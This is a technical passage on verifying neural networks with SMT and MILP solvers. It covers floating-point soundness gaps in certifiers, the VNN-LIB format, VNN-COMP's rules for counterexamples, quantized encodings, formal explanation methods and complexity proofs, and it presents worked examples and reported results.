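These differences are tiny (2⁻²⁶ is about 0.000000015) and usually matter only if a later layer magnifies them or two outputs are nearly equal. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how often they produce a false guarantee. The experiments used a certifier, a program that proves that no change to an image within a given radius alters its predicted class. This certifier multiplies the radius by a limit on how fast the outputs can change, then checks that the highest output leads the others by more than that product. It uses exact fractions and is formally verified, but like an SMT formula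 over the reals, it ignores rounding in the network.

On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false guarantees at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found no false guarantees.

Murray then sabotaged the digit classifier by adding one million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and setting the output layer's biases to cancel the effect. In real arithmetic the network hardly changes, but in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding at such large values discards small digits, as in the sum above. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a differently classified image within the radius. The same attack on the other two classifiers produced 204 and 370 false guarantees. Rounding therefore seems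 to be a minor risk for a network trained in the ordinary way, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted source.

Rounding inside the solver is a separate problem that mainly affects specialized verifiers and MILP solvers. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot describe a significant gap between what verifiers guarantee in theory and what their floating-point implementations deliver.

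### A checking procedure

1. Compare outputs. Leave out the property, fix every input in the formula to a value that the network can represent exactly, and have the solver return the outputs. These queries are easy because each variable has only one possible value. Compare the results with the running network on many samples, both real data and random points from the region. In a small network, rounding usually affects only the last few of about seven significant digits, so a larger difference suggests a copying error. A separate program that evaluates the network with exact fractions should agree with the solver exactly.
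2. Check that the outputs are unique. Keep the inputs fixed and assert that some output differs from the value found in step 1. The answer should be "unsat". If it is "sat", the constraints leave some neuron undetermined, for example because a ReLU constraint omits the case z = 0.
3. Test the boundaries. Random samples almost never produce a pre-activation of exactly 0 or an exact tie, but the solver can find such inputs if the query includes z = 0 or o₁ = o₂. In the three-input network, (2, 3, 0) makes both outputs 0, and both the formula and the program should choose class 1. Small whole numbers involve no rounding here, so a disagreement means that the encoding is wrong. Inputs slightly to either side of a boundary are also worth testing, although rounding can explain a disagreement there.
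4. Replay every counterexample. The solver may return a value such as x = 1/3, which has no exact binary form. Round it to a number that the network accepts, check that it is still in the region, and run the network. If the violation disappears, ask for a clearer one, for example with o₂ ≥ o₁ + 0.001 instead of o₂ > o₁.
5. For an "unsat" answer, ask for a proof and run an independent checker on it. This catches errors in the solver, including rounding errors. It can't catch a wrong weight, because the proof concerns only the formula.

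Most reported counterexamples still violate the property when the network is run, but some don't. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated networks from a verification competition into C code. Verifiers had reported counterexamples for 208 of the properties, and the C code reproduced a violation for 206 of them. For the other two, none of the eleven reported counterexamples produced a violation.

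### ONNX and VNN-LIB

Specialized verifiers usually read the network and the property from separate files. The network is in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that stores the weights and a graph of operations such as matrix multiplication and ReLU. The property is in VNN-LIB, a query language based on SMT-LIB. An SMT-LIB file has to contain the whole network as constraints, whereas a VNN-LIB file does not specify which ONNX file to use. The user passes the verifier the VNN-LIB file together with the ONNX file that runs in deployment. This avoids copying the weights into constraints by hand, but the verifier still has to interpret the network correctly.

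Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX does not fix the order of arithmetic operations, so one file can give different results on different software or hardware. ONNX also has no formal semantics, or mathematical definition of what each file computes. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that a working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but had announced no release date by 2026.

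The first version of VNN-LIB was a list of assertions in a subset of SMT-LIB. Names beginning with X stood for inputs, and names beginning with Y stood for outputs. Roy and colleagues explain that it had no formal grammar, so verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It assumed a single network with one input array and one output array, and users could not state whether the numbers were real or floating-point.

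Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025. After a line with the version number, the first query about the three-input network is

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,3])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[0,0]) (<= X[0,0] 4.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[0,1]) (<= X[0,1] 4.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X[0,2]) (<= X[0,2] 4.0)))
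(assert (< Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
```

Anyone who writes a query with the type `real` allows the solver to treat the network as a function over the real numbers, and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the running program. With `float32`, the query is about 32-bit execution.

Version 2.0 also allows several inputs and outputs, and assertions about neurons inside the network. A query can declare several networks and state that two of them are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights. A solver can then reuse bounds from one network for the other, such as when checking whether a compressed network's outputs still match the original's. Roy and colleagues defined the meaning of every query mathematically and formalized the standard in the proof assistant Agda. A standard format for proofs of "unsat" is so far only a proposal.

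### What counts as a counterexample

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, has to decide automatically whether a reported counterexample is real. Earlier editions accepted small violations of the constraints to allow for rounding. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this changed the problem, because loosening the constraints could give a solution to a query that had none. One verifier could then prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both answers would count as correct.

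Suppose a network returns its input, the region is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the claim is that the output stays below 1.00005. The claim is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 1.00005 would count as a counterexample.

The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organizers ignore the verifier's reported output and run the reported input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX networks. If the resulting output satisfies the query exactly, the counterexample is correct. If the output misses by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample goes into a separate class, because a valid counterexample near the boundary can fail slightly when a different program runs the network. It still earns full points, but it does not count as evidence against a verifier that returned "unsat". In the example, x = 1 would fall into this class, since its output of 1 is 0.00005 short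 of a violation.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference program rounds too, so a counterexample extremely close to the boundary could still change class on another platform.

### Encoding the arithmetic itself

A formula can also include the rounding. SMT-LIB has a floating-point logic, QF_FP, in which every operation specifies how to round its result. The following query asks whether the sum from earlier can equal 1 in 32-bit arithmetic:

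```
(set-logic QF_FP)
(define-fun big () Float32 ((_ to_fp 8 24) RNE 16777216.0))
(define-fun one () Float32 ((_ to_fp 8 24) RNE 1.0))
(assert (fp.eq (fp.sub RNE (fp.add RNE big one) big) one))
(check-sat)              ; answer: unsat
```

RNE means rounding to the nearest number, with ties going to the even one. The same equation is true in linear real arithmetic. To match a network, the formula has to encode every addition in the order the program performs it, so it applies only to that implementation.

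A formula with rounded operations is much harder to solve. These operations are not linear, so the simplex procedure can't handle them even once every phase is fixed, and solvers typically translate them into Boolean circuits. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers requires multiplying two 24-bit factors, which takes 576 one-bit products before any addition or rounding, though fewer if one number is a constant weight. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* uses real arithmetic for this reason.

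Quantized networks store their weights and activations as small integers, often 8-bit, and bit-vector logic can express their arithmetic exactly. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) defines a fixed-point number with b bits, f of them for the fraction, as n/2ᶠ for a whole number n from −2ᵇ⁻¹ to 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1. With b = 8 and f = 4, the range is −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 0.0625. A weight of 0.3 becomes 5/16, and an activation of 1.5 is 24/16. Their product is 7.5/16, which is halfway between two representable numbers, so the result depends on the rounding rule. The sum 7.5 + 1 is out of range, and some hardware returns the maximum, 7.9375, while other hardware wraps around to −7.5. The formula has to use the same rounding and overflow rules as the hardware.

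In theory, quantization need not make verification harder. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the property is a bit-vector formula. This would make it harder than verification over the reals if, as most researchers believe, NP and PSPACE differ. Alsmann and colleagues argue that many readers misunderstood this result. They prove that verification is NP-complete for a network stored at a fixed precision, with either linear or bit-vector properties, just as it is for exact rational weights. The PSPACE result applies when the property is a bit-vector formula and the precision is a separate part of the problem. In practice, the quantized networks that solvers can handle are still much smaller than the real-valued ones.

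### Software verifiers on network code

Another way to include the rounding is to verify the program itself. Software verifiers take C code and try to prove that an assertion in it can never fail. Manino and colleagues released NeuroCodeBench 2.0 in October 2025 to test how well these verifiers handle neural networks. Its 912 verification tasks range from single activation functions to complete networks. The correct answer is known for every task, with 450 properties that hold and 462 that do not. To find the answers for functions of one number, they often tried every possible 32-bit input. They also built networks whose behaviour they could derive mathematically, and used counterexamples that they had checked in the C code.

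The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases over the real numbers, but it can decrease in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, where an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. A proof over the reals that SoftSign never decreases therefore doesn't hold for code that uses this arithmetic.

They ran eight verifiers from a 2024 software verification competition, with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time per task:

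| Verifier | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

Most of the errors were reports of nonexistent violations, which a replay would catch. PeSCo's ten errors were more serious because it declared unsafe code safe. Some correct verdicts may also be lucky guesses.

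Many errors involved functions such as the exponential, which the C code calls from a mathematics library. When Manino and colleagues added the source code of one such library to the tasks, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's incorrect verdicts on the affected tasks disappeared.

The verifiers rarely succeeded beyond very small networks. They solved 42% of the tasks on average for single layers with 2 to 10 values, but less than 10% for every type of complete network. ESBMC was the most successful of the verifiers that made no errors. For one type of network, it solved every task with 5 inputs and 15 to 40 hidden neurons, but only four tasks with 8 inputs and none with more inputs. For another type, it proved properties only when the layers had 4 neurons, although it found some violations in wider layers. On networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, CBMC solved 80 of 296 tasks and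 the other seven verifiers solved none. By comparison, Manino and colleagues note that verifiers that assume real arithmetic can prove robustness for networks with more than a million neurons.

Newer versions have not clearly closed the gap. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 tasks but gave 10 incorrect verdicts. Its 2026 version gave no incorrect verdicts but solved only 114 tasks.

### Bounding the rounding error instead

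For larger networks, a more practical method is to keep the formula over the reals and add a safety margin. Suppose that for every input in the region, each output of the running network is within δ of its exact value. If the exact output for class c exceeds every other output by more than 2δ, the running network must also choose c. The query then asks for an input where

o_c − oⱼ ≤ 2δ for some j ≠ c,

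and "unsat" proves the property for the running network too.

In the three-input network, adding up the largest possible rounding error of each 32-bit operation gives a δ of less than 0.000002. To prove class 1, the listing's condition o₁ < o₂ therefore becomes

```
(assert (<= (- o1 o2) 0.000004))
```

With x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, the difference is always 10, so the earlier guarantee also holds in 32-bit arithmetic. However, the solver can no longer prove anything about inputs closer to a tie than the margin.

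Murray uses the same idea to correct the certifier, bounding the rounding error over the whole region around each image. The corrected certifier takes milliseconds per image and rejects every false guarantee found in the earlier experiments. It certifies almost as many correctly classified images as before on all the models tested except the one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For the sabotaged networks, the error bound is so large that the certifier certifies nothing.

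## Asking questions of the encoded network

Once a network is encoded, a new question only requires changing the input region and the negated property. Comparing two networks requires encoding both, and explaining a prediction usually takes a series of queries, but each query has the same form.

### One class throughout a region

The simplest question is whether a small change to an input can change its class. For an input s and a distance ε, the region is

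sᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ sᵢ + ε for every feature i,

together with the domain bounds. The negated property is that the network predicts some other class.

The three-input network assigns (1, 1, 3) to class 1. With ε = 1.2 the query is unsatisfiable, so every input in the domain within that distance is also in class 1. With ε = 1.25 the solver can return (0, 2.25, 1.75), whose outputs are −0.25 and 0.25, so it belongs to class 2. Further queries narrow the limit on ε to 11/9, about 1.22.

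Here ε limits the change to each feature separately. A limit on the sum of the absolute changes can also be written in linear arithmetic by splitting each absolute value into two cases. A limit on Euclidean distance involves squared variables, so linear arithmetic cannot express it.

### Whether two networks agree

Engineers often replace a network with a compressed or retrained version and want to know whether it still behaves the same. The query contains the constraints of both networks, which share the input variables but have separate variables for everything else, and it asserts that their outputs disagree. Eleftheriadis and colleagues distinguish several kinds of agreement:

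- Strict equivalence: all outputs are equal.
- Approximate equivalence: the outputs differ by less than a chosen amount.
- Argmax equivalence: the predicted class is the same.

Compare the three-input network with a classifier that has no hidden neurons and outputs o₁′ = 6x₁ + 5x₃ and o₂′ = 4x₂. At (1, 1, 3) the network's outputs are 5 and −5 and the classifier's are 21 and 4, so the two are not strictly equivalent. For argmax equivalence, the query asserts

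(o₁ ≥ o₂ ∧ o₂′ > o₁′) ∨ (o₂ > o₁ ∧ o₁′ ≥ o₂′).

This is unsatisfiable on the domain, because the network predicts class 1 there exactly when 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂.

Eleftheriadis and colleagues ran such queries in Z3 with a limit of ten minutes. They trained pairs of networks to recognize whether a string of ten bits contains three or more 1s in a row, and asked whether the two networks in a pair could predict different classes:

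| Hidden neurons, one layer | Hidden neurons, two layers | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 + 5 | Can differ | 0.23 s |
| 20 | 10 + 10 | Can differ | 0.4 s |
| 35 | 15 + 15 | Always agree | 182 s |
| 50 | 20 + 20 | Can differ | 86 s |
| 100 | 30 + 30 | Can differ | 240 s |
| 150 | 40 + 40 | Can differ | 450 s |
| 200 | 50 + 50 | None | Timeout |
| 300 | 60 + 60 | None | Timeout |

If only 0s and 1s count as inputs, running both networks in each pair on all 1,024 strings would show almost at once whether they agree. There are too many possible images to test this way. For four of five pairs of digit classifiers with 10 to 200 neurons per hidden layer, Z3 took 17 to 118 seconds to find an image on which the two networks disagree. It ran out of memory on the fifth pair.

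Proving agreement is much harder than finding a disagreement. Z3 could prove that even a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 neurons agrees with an exact copy of itself, though this took about 26 minutes. But exact copies are unusually easy, probably because the solver can simplify identical constraints before it begins to search. For a digit classifier with 10 hidden neurons, the argmax query about an exact copy took less than 3 seconds, but it timed out after Eleftheriadis and colleagues changed one of the copy's 7,960 weights and biases. The approximate queries still finished in 30 seconds with one changed parameter, but timed out with two.

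### Which features suffice for a prediction

An abductive explanation is a subset of an input's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. It is minimal if dropping any of its values would lose the guarantee. The deletion algorithm, which Carvalho and colleagues used to compare encodings, finds a minimal explanation as follows:

1. Fix every feature to its value in the input.
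2. Free one feature and ask the solver for an input in a different class.
3. If the answer is "unsat", leave the feature free. If it is "sat", fix the feature again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature. The values that are still fixed form the explanation.

The queries for the input (1, 1, 3) can go after the line `(assert (< o1 o2))` in the earlier SMT-LIB listing. The command `push` saves the current constraints and `pop` restores them.

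```
(push 1)                 ; free x2
(assert (= x1 1.0))
(assert (= x3 3.0))
(check-sat)              ; unsat: leave x2 free
(pop 1)

(push 1)                 ; free x1 as well
(assert (= x3 3.0))
(check-sat)              ; sat, e.g. (0, 4, 3): keep x1
(pop 1)

(push 1)                 ; free x3 instead
(assert (= x1 1.0))
(check-sat)              ; sat, e.g. (1, 4, 0): keep x3
(pop 1)
```

The explanation is x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3. The two "sat" answers show that neither value is enough alone. Like (1, 4, 0), the input (0, 4, 3) belongs to class 2, with outputs of −1 and 1.

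A different order of features gives a different explanation:

| Order | Feature left free | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | x₂ | x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁ | x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | x₃ | x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 |

All three explanations are correct and minimal. In larger problems the order can also change how many features the explanation contains.

In the example, the algorithm can free any one of the three features but no two together, so testing each feature separately would not work. Each query has to build on the earlier answers. One pass, with one solver call per feature, is enough because freeing more features only adds inputs to the region. If freeing a feature allows a change of class at one step, it would still allow one later.

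A minimal explanation is not always the smallest one. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* finds the smallest by collecting counterexamples. If an input in another class differs from the original only in certain features, every explanation must fix at least one of those features, or that input would satisfy it too. The algorithm repeatedly proposes the smallest set of features that meets every requirement found so far, and stops when the solver proves that the set is sufficient. In the example, the inputs (1, 4, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 4, 3) mean that an explanation must fix a feature from {x₂, x₃}, one from {x₁, x₃} and one from {x₁, x₂}. No single feature meets all three requirements, so the smallest explanation has two features. This method can need exponentially many solver calls.

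Another shortcut uses an unsat core, a subset of a query's constraints that is contradictory on its own. Kolárik and colleagues note that most modern SMT solvers can produce one. If the query fixes each feature with a separate named constraint, a single call gives an abductive explanation, which consists of the feature values in the core. This explanation may not be minimal, but the deletion algorithm can start from it and skip the features outside the core.

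### From tables to images

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (AAAI 2019) tested both algorithms on 12 public datasets with 9 to 32 features, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Minimal explanations fixed 60.5% of the features on average, but on one dataset with 14 features, they ranged from one feature to all 14.

Images were much harder to explain. For networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons that distinguish two handwritten digits, the MILP solver took about 53 seconds per explanation, and the SMT solvers did not finish any within an hour. The explanations fixed 64% of the 784 pixels on average. The algorithm tried to free pixels from the top left to the bottom right, so it kept mainly the lower part of the image. The paper concedes that such an explanation, though logically correct, may give no "reasonable hint" of why the network chose that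 class. It suggests other orders, such as starting with dark pixels or those far from the center.

Part of the difficulty is that the other pixels can take any values, including ones that make the image look nothing like the original. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) therefore lets the free pixels change by at most ε. This weakens the guarantee but can shorten the explanation. In the three-input example with ε = 2, x₁ and x₂ stay between 0 and 3, and fixing x₃ = 3 is enough to guarantee class 1. With ε = 1, the explanation is empty because no change of that size affects the class.

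Wu and colleagues found that the explanation for an image of a 2 included parts of the dark background as well as the digit. They interpret this to mean that the classification depends on certain pixels not being white, since the image might otherwise be a 0 or a 3. Each pixel in the explanation also comes with a counterexample, an altered image that the network classifies differently, which the solver already produced when it answered "sat".

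*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX. The paper appeared at AAAI in January 2026 as *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*. To choose the order in which it tries to free pixels, VeriX+ lets one pixel at a time vary by ε and computes a lower bound on the output for the predicted class. It starts with the pixels that have the highest bounds, because they probably matter least.

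VeriX+ also tests pixels in batches. If a query shows that half the pixels can vary together without changing the class, it frees them all at once. Otherwise, it splits that half and tries again. This takes two checks if every pixel is irrelevant and about 1.5 checks per pixel if none is. In a network with ten classes, a check can require nine solver calls, one for each other class, so VeriX+ starts with the runner-up class, where a counterexample is most likely.

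The table shows averages for the first 100 test images, leaving out those with an empty explanation. The value of ε was 5% for digits and 1% for the other images.

| Images and network | Pixels, VeriX | Pixels, VeriX+ | Time, VeriX | Time, VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 186.7 | 179.5 | 92 s | 28 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 105.7 | 100.8 | 439 s | 42 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529.4 | 333.6 | 615 s | 150 s |
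| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569.0 | 355.8 | 1,898 s | 251 s |
| Small photographs, fully connected | 588.9 | 465.8 | 438 s | 239 s |
| Small photographs, convolutional | 664.8 | 553.5 | 1,617 s | 371 s |

The reduction in size comes entirely from the new order, because testing pixels in batches gives the same explanation as testing them one at a time. Batches do save time, cutting the average on the convolutional digit network from 399 to 46 seconds with the original order. *FAME*, by Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, avoids choosing an order and uses approximate bounds to discard irrelevant features.

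### Widening the explanation

An interval explanation allows a range for each feature, whereas an abductive explanation either fixes a feature to one value or leaves it free. One way to find an interval explanation is to start from an abductive one and widen the range of one feature at a time for as long as the solver returns "unsat", using binary search to find the limits.

In the example, class 1 is guaranteed for every x₂ when 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 16. If we start from x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, the result again depends on which variable's range we widen first. Widening x₁ first gives x₁ ≥ 1/6 and x₃ ≥ 3, because x₃ then cannot decrease without violating the condition. Widening x₃ first gives x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 2.

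Intervals can't express that a low value of one feature is acceptable if another is high. Craig interpolation can produce formulas that do. If two formulas A and B contradict each other, a Craig interpolant is a formula I such that

- A implies I,
- I and B contradict each other, and
- every variable in I occurs in both A and B.

To explain a prediction, let A be the input or an existing explanation, and let B contain the network, the domain and the negated class. The neurons' variables occur only in B, so the interpolant I is a formula about the features. The original input satisfies I because A implies I. Every input in the domain that satisfies I has the predicted class, because I contradicts B.

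Solvers construct interpolants from the proof of "unsat". Let A be x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3. As shown earlier, class 2 requires 4x₂ > 6x₁ + 5x₃ on this domain. Since x₂ is at most 4, B implies

6x₁ + 5x₃ < 16,

whereas A gives 6x₁ + 5x₃ = 21. The numbers 6 and 5 are the multipliers from Farkas' lemma. Any threshold from 16 to 21 separates A from B, so 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 21 is an interpolant and so is 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 16. Interpolation methods differ in the threshold they choose. Logicians call the formula with 21 stronger because fewer inputs satisfy it.

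The condition x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 from Kolárik and colleagues is also an interpolant because the values 1 and 3 satisfy it and it guarantees class 1.

If A also includes x₂ = 1, the proof can use this value instead of the bound x₂ ≤ 4. The weak interpolant is then 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂, which is the network's exact decision function. The explanations cover very different shares of the domain:

| Explanation of class 1 | Share of the domain's volume |
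|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 | 0% |
| x₁ ≥ 1/6 and x₃ ≥ 3 | 24% |
| x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 2 | 37.5% |
| x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | 50% |
| 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 21 | 54% |
| 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 16 | 73% |
| 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂ | 91% (all of class 1) |

A larger network rarely gives such a neat result. Its proof has many branches, each of which can add inequalities to the interpolant.

### Space explanations in practice

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, use the term "space explanation" for any formula over the features that guarantees a class. Their tool, SpEXplAIn, computes these formulas by interpolation with the SMT solver OpenSMT2. They compared three kinds of explanation for a network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 medical features. It had one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and the averages cover a dataset of 303 patients:

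| Method | Features relaxed | Terms in the formula | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Interval | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Interpolation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

Interpolation was the fastest method and relaxed every feature, but its formulas were more than five times as long as the interval explanations. A relaxed feature is not fixed to a single value, though its permitted range may still be narrow. Labbaf and colleagues found that the interval and interpolation regions for the same patient typically overlapped without either containing the other. Interpolation can also start from an interval explanation, which guarantees a larger region. This took 2.53 seconds on average and gave formulas with 63.5 terms.

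For digit images and a network with 200 hidden neurons, the length of the formula depended heavily on the interpolation method. Three of the five methods produced 209 equations and inequalities per image on average. The method with the strongest formulas produced 927 and relaxed no pixels, so its result covered only the original image. The method with the weakest formulas produced 67,331. All five took about 10 seconds per image.

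An unsat core can shorten these formulas. With one of the interpolation methods, the core reduced the heart-attack formulas from 51 terms to 39 in about half a second. Removing every unnecessary term left only 6.4 terms but took 8 seconds. On the digits, shortening the 209-term formulas exceeded the two-hour limit for 50 images.

### How far such formulas explain a prediction

Supporters of formal explanations point out that more popular methods lack guarantees. LIME, for example, makes many altered copies of an input, runs the network on them and fits a simple model to the results. Near (1, 1, 3), the second neuron of the three-input network is inactive and o₁ = 2x₁ + x₃, so a linear model fitted there gives x₂ a weight of 0. But with x₁ at 0 and x₃ still at 3, raising x₂ from 1 to 4 changes the class.

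Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, warns that an explanation without guarantees can be consistent with opposite predictions, and mentions one that fitted both an approved and a rejected loan application. Wu, Wu and Barrett describe a hypothetical skin-diagnosis model that gives different diagnoses to patients with the same lesions but different skin tones, and whose explanation lists only the lesions. This explanation would conceal the bias. An abductive explanation would have to include skin tone, because the solver would find two patients who differ only in skin tone and receive different diagnoses.

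A correct formula may still not help anyone understand the prediction. Few people can learn much from 209 inequalities over 784 pixels, or from a list of 500 pixels that must stay fixed. Labbaf and colleagues acknowledge that their unsimplified formulas are too complicated to read, and found the `simplify` commands of Z3 and CVC5 insufficient. Short explanations are easier to read, but a prediction can have several. The input (1, 1, 3) has three minimal explanations, and nothing in the logic makes one of them the real reason for the prediction.

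These explanations also do not reveal what any neuron represents, because they depend only on the decision function. The three-input network and the classifier without hidden neurons predict the same class throughout the domain, so they have exactly the same explanations. The neurons' formulas may not reveal what they represent either. In *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, Dethise and Canini divide an input region into the pieces on which a network is linear and compute the exact linear function for each piece. Their method can do the same for neurons inside the network, but they caution that these values may not be interpretable.

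Kolárik and colleagues reply that users do not have to read the raw formula. SpEXplAIn can shorten it, restrict the explanation to a few chosen features, or draw the region in two dimensions as a slice or a projection. A slice shows two features and fixes the others at their original values, so it is exact but reveals little about the others. A projection shows every pair of values that occurs somewhere in the region, which can make the region look much larger than it is. For digits, the tool can also take a simplified description of the explanation, find the point in it closest to a reference point, and display that point as an image, with shades that indicate how much each pixel can vary.

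These pictures make the formulas easier to inspect, but they can also mislead. Labbaf and colleagues say that some relations in their heart-attack plots resemble real-world phenomena, such as risk rising with age and with falling blood pressure. But doctors usually regard high blood pressure as the danger, so the formula may describe a peculiarity of the network or its training data. That is useful to discover, but it shouldn't be taken as medical knowledge.

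The evidence for the reply consists mainly of examples and measurements of size, coverage and time. Wu, Li and colleagues leave to future work the question of how useful their explanations are to people. They did find that the size of an explanation can help detect wrong predictions, without anyone having to read the explanation. For a digit classifier, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the prediction was correct and 399 when it was wrong. A simple classifier that used the explanation's size and the network's confidence told correct from incorrect predictions with 82% accuracy on digits and 73% on traffic signs, in test sets where about half of the predictions were wrong.

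## How solving time grows with width and depth

The size of a network's formula is roughly proportional to the number of weights, but solving time depends mostly on how many combinations of neuron phases the solver has to rule out. Width and depth affect formula size and solving time differently.

### Formula size and phase patterns

Consider two classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image and ten classes. One has a single hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons, and the other has fourteen hidden layers of 50. Their direct encodings compare as follows:

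| | One layer of 200 | Fourteen layers of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 158,800 | 72,200 |
| Variables | 1,194 | 2,194 |
| Linear equations | 210 | 710 |
| ReLU constraints | 200 | 700 |
| Phase patterns, at most | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 5.3 × 10²¹⁰ |

The first network has 784 × 200 + 200 × 10 weights, and the second has 784 × 50 + 13 × 50 × 50 + 50 × 10. Their formulas take up roughly 5 and 2.5 megabytes of text when every weight is written as an exact fraction.

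The deep network has fewer than half as many weights but 3.5 times as many ReLU neurons. More weights make each step of the simplex procedure slower, because the solver has longer equations to update. More ReLU neurons can multiply the number of linear problems it has to solve. The last row of the table gives only an upper limit, since some neurons are stable, many patterns are contradictory, and one learned clause can rule out a huge number of patterns.

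### Why the problem is in NP

The basic question is whether some input in a region makes the outputs satisfy given linear inequalities. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use the phases of the neurons as the evidence. In outline, the check is:

1. Take a proposed phase for every ReLU neuron. If the query contains an "or", such as "class 2 or class 3 wins", also take a proposed choice between the alternatives.
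2. Replace each ReLU constraint with z ≥ 0 and a = z if the proposed phase is active, or with z ≤ 0 and a = 0 if it is inactive. All the constraints are now linear.
3. Solve the resulting linear program, which takes polynomial time. For a strict inequality such as o₁ < o₂, require o₁ + t ≤ o₂ and t ≤ 1, maximize t, and check that the result is positive.

A choice of phases passes the check exactly when the query has a solution with those phases.

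The original proof by Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as evidence. Sälzer and Lange point out that the proof does not limit how many digits this input might need. Linear programming closes this gap, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of polynomial length.

By the same argument, the maximum number of linear programs needed depends on the number of ReLU neurons, not on the size of the formula. A network with ten ReLU neurons has at most 1,024 phase patterns, so 1,024 linear programs are enough to answer a question about it, however many inputs and weights it has. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time for any fixed limit on the number of ReLU neurons.

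### Why the problem is NP-hard

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Proofs of NP-hardness usually translate a known NP-hard problem into the new one. Here the known problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or negated variables.

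Sälzer and Lange give a translation that needs only one hidden layer. The network has an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables. For each clause c, let s_c be the sum of its three terms, where a variable contributes xᵢ and a negated variable contributes 1 − xᵢ. The network's output is

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σ_c ReLU(1 − s_c).

Each square bracket equals the distance from xᵢ to ½, which is at most ½ and equals ½ only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. The last sum subtracts 1 for every clause whose three terms are all 0, and nothing for a clause with at least one term equal to 1. The output can therefore reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

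For example, take

(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₂ ∨ X₃ ∨ X₄).

The network has 11 ReLU neurons, two for each variable and one for each clause. The question is whether y can equal 2. The input (0, 1, 1, 0) gives y = 2, so making X₂ and X₃ true satisfies the formula. The input (0, 0, 0, 0) gives y = 1 because the first clause fails, and setting every input to ½ gives y = 0.

Katz and colleagues had also translated 3-SAT into a network, but their way of forcing inputs towards 0 or 1 does not work. They required

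ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

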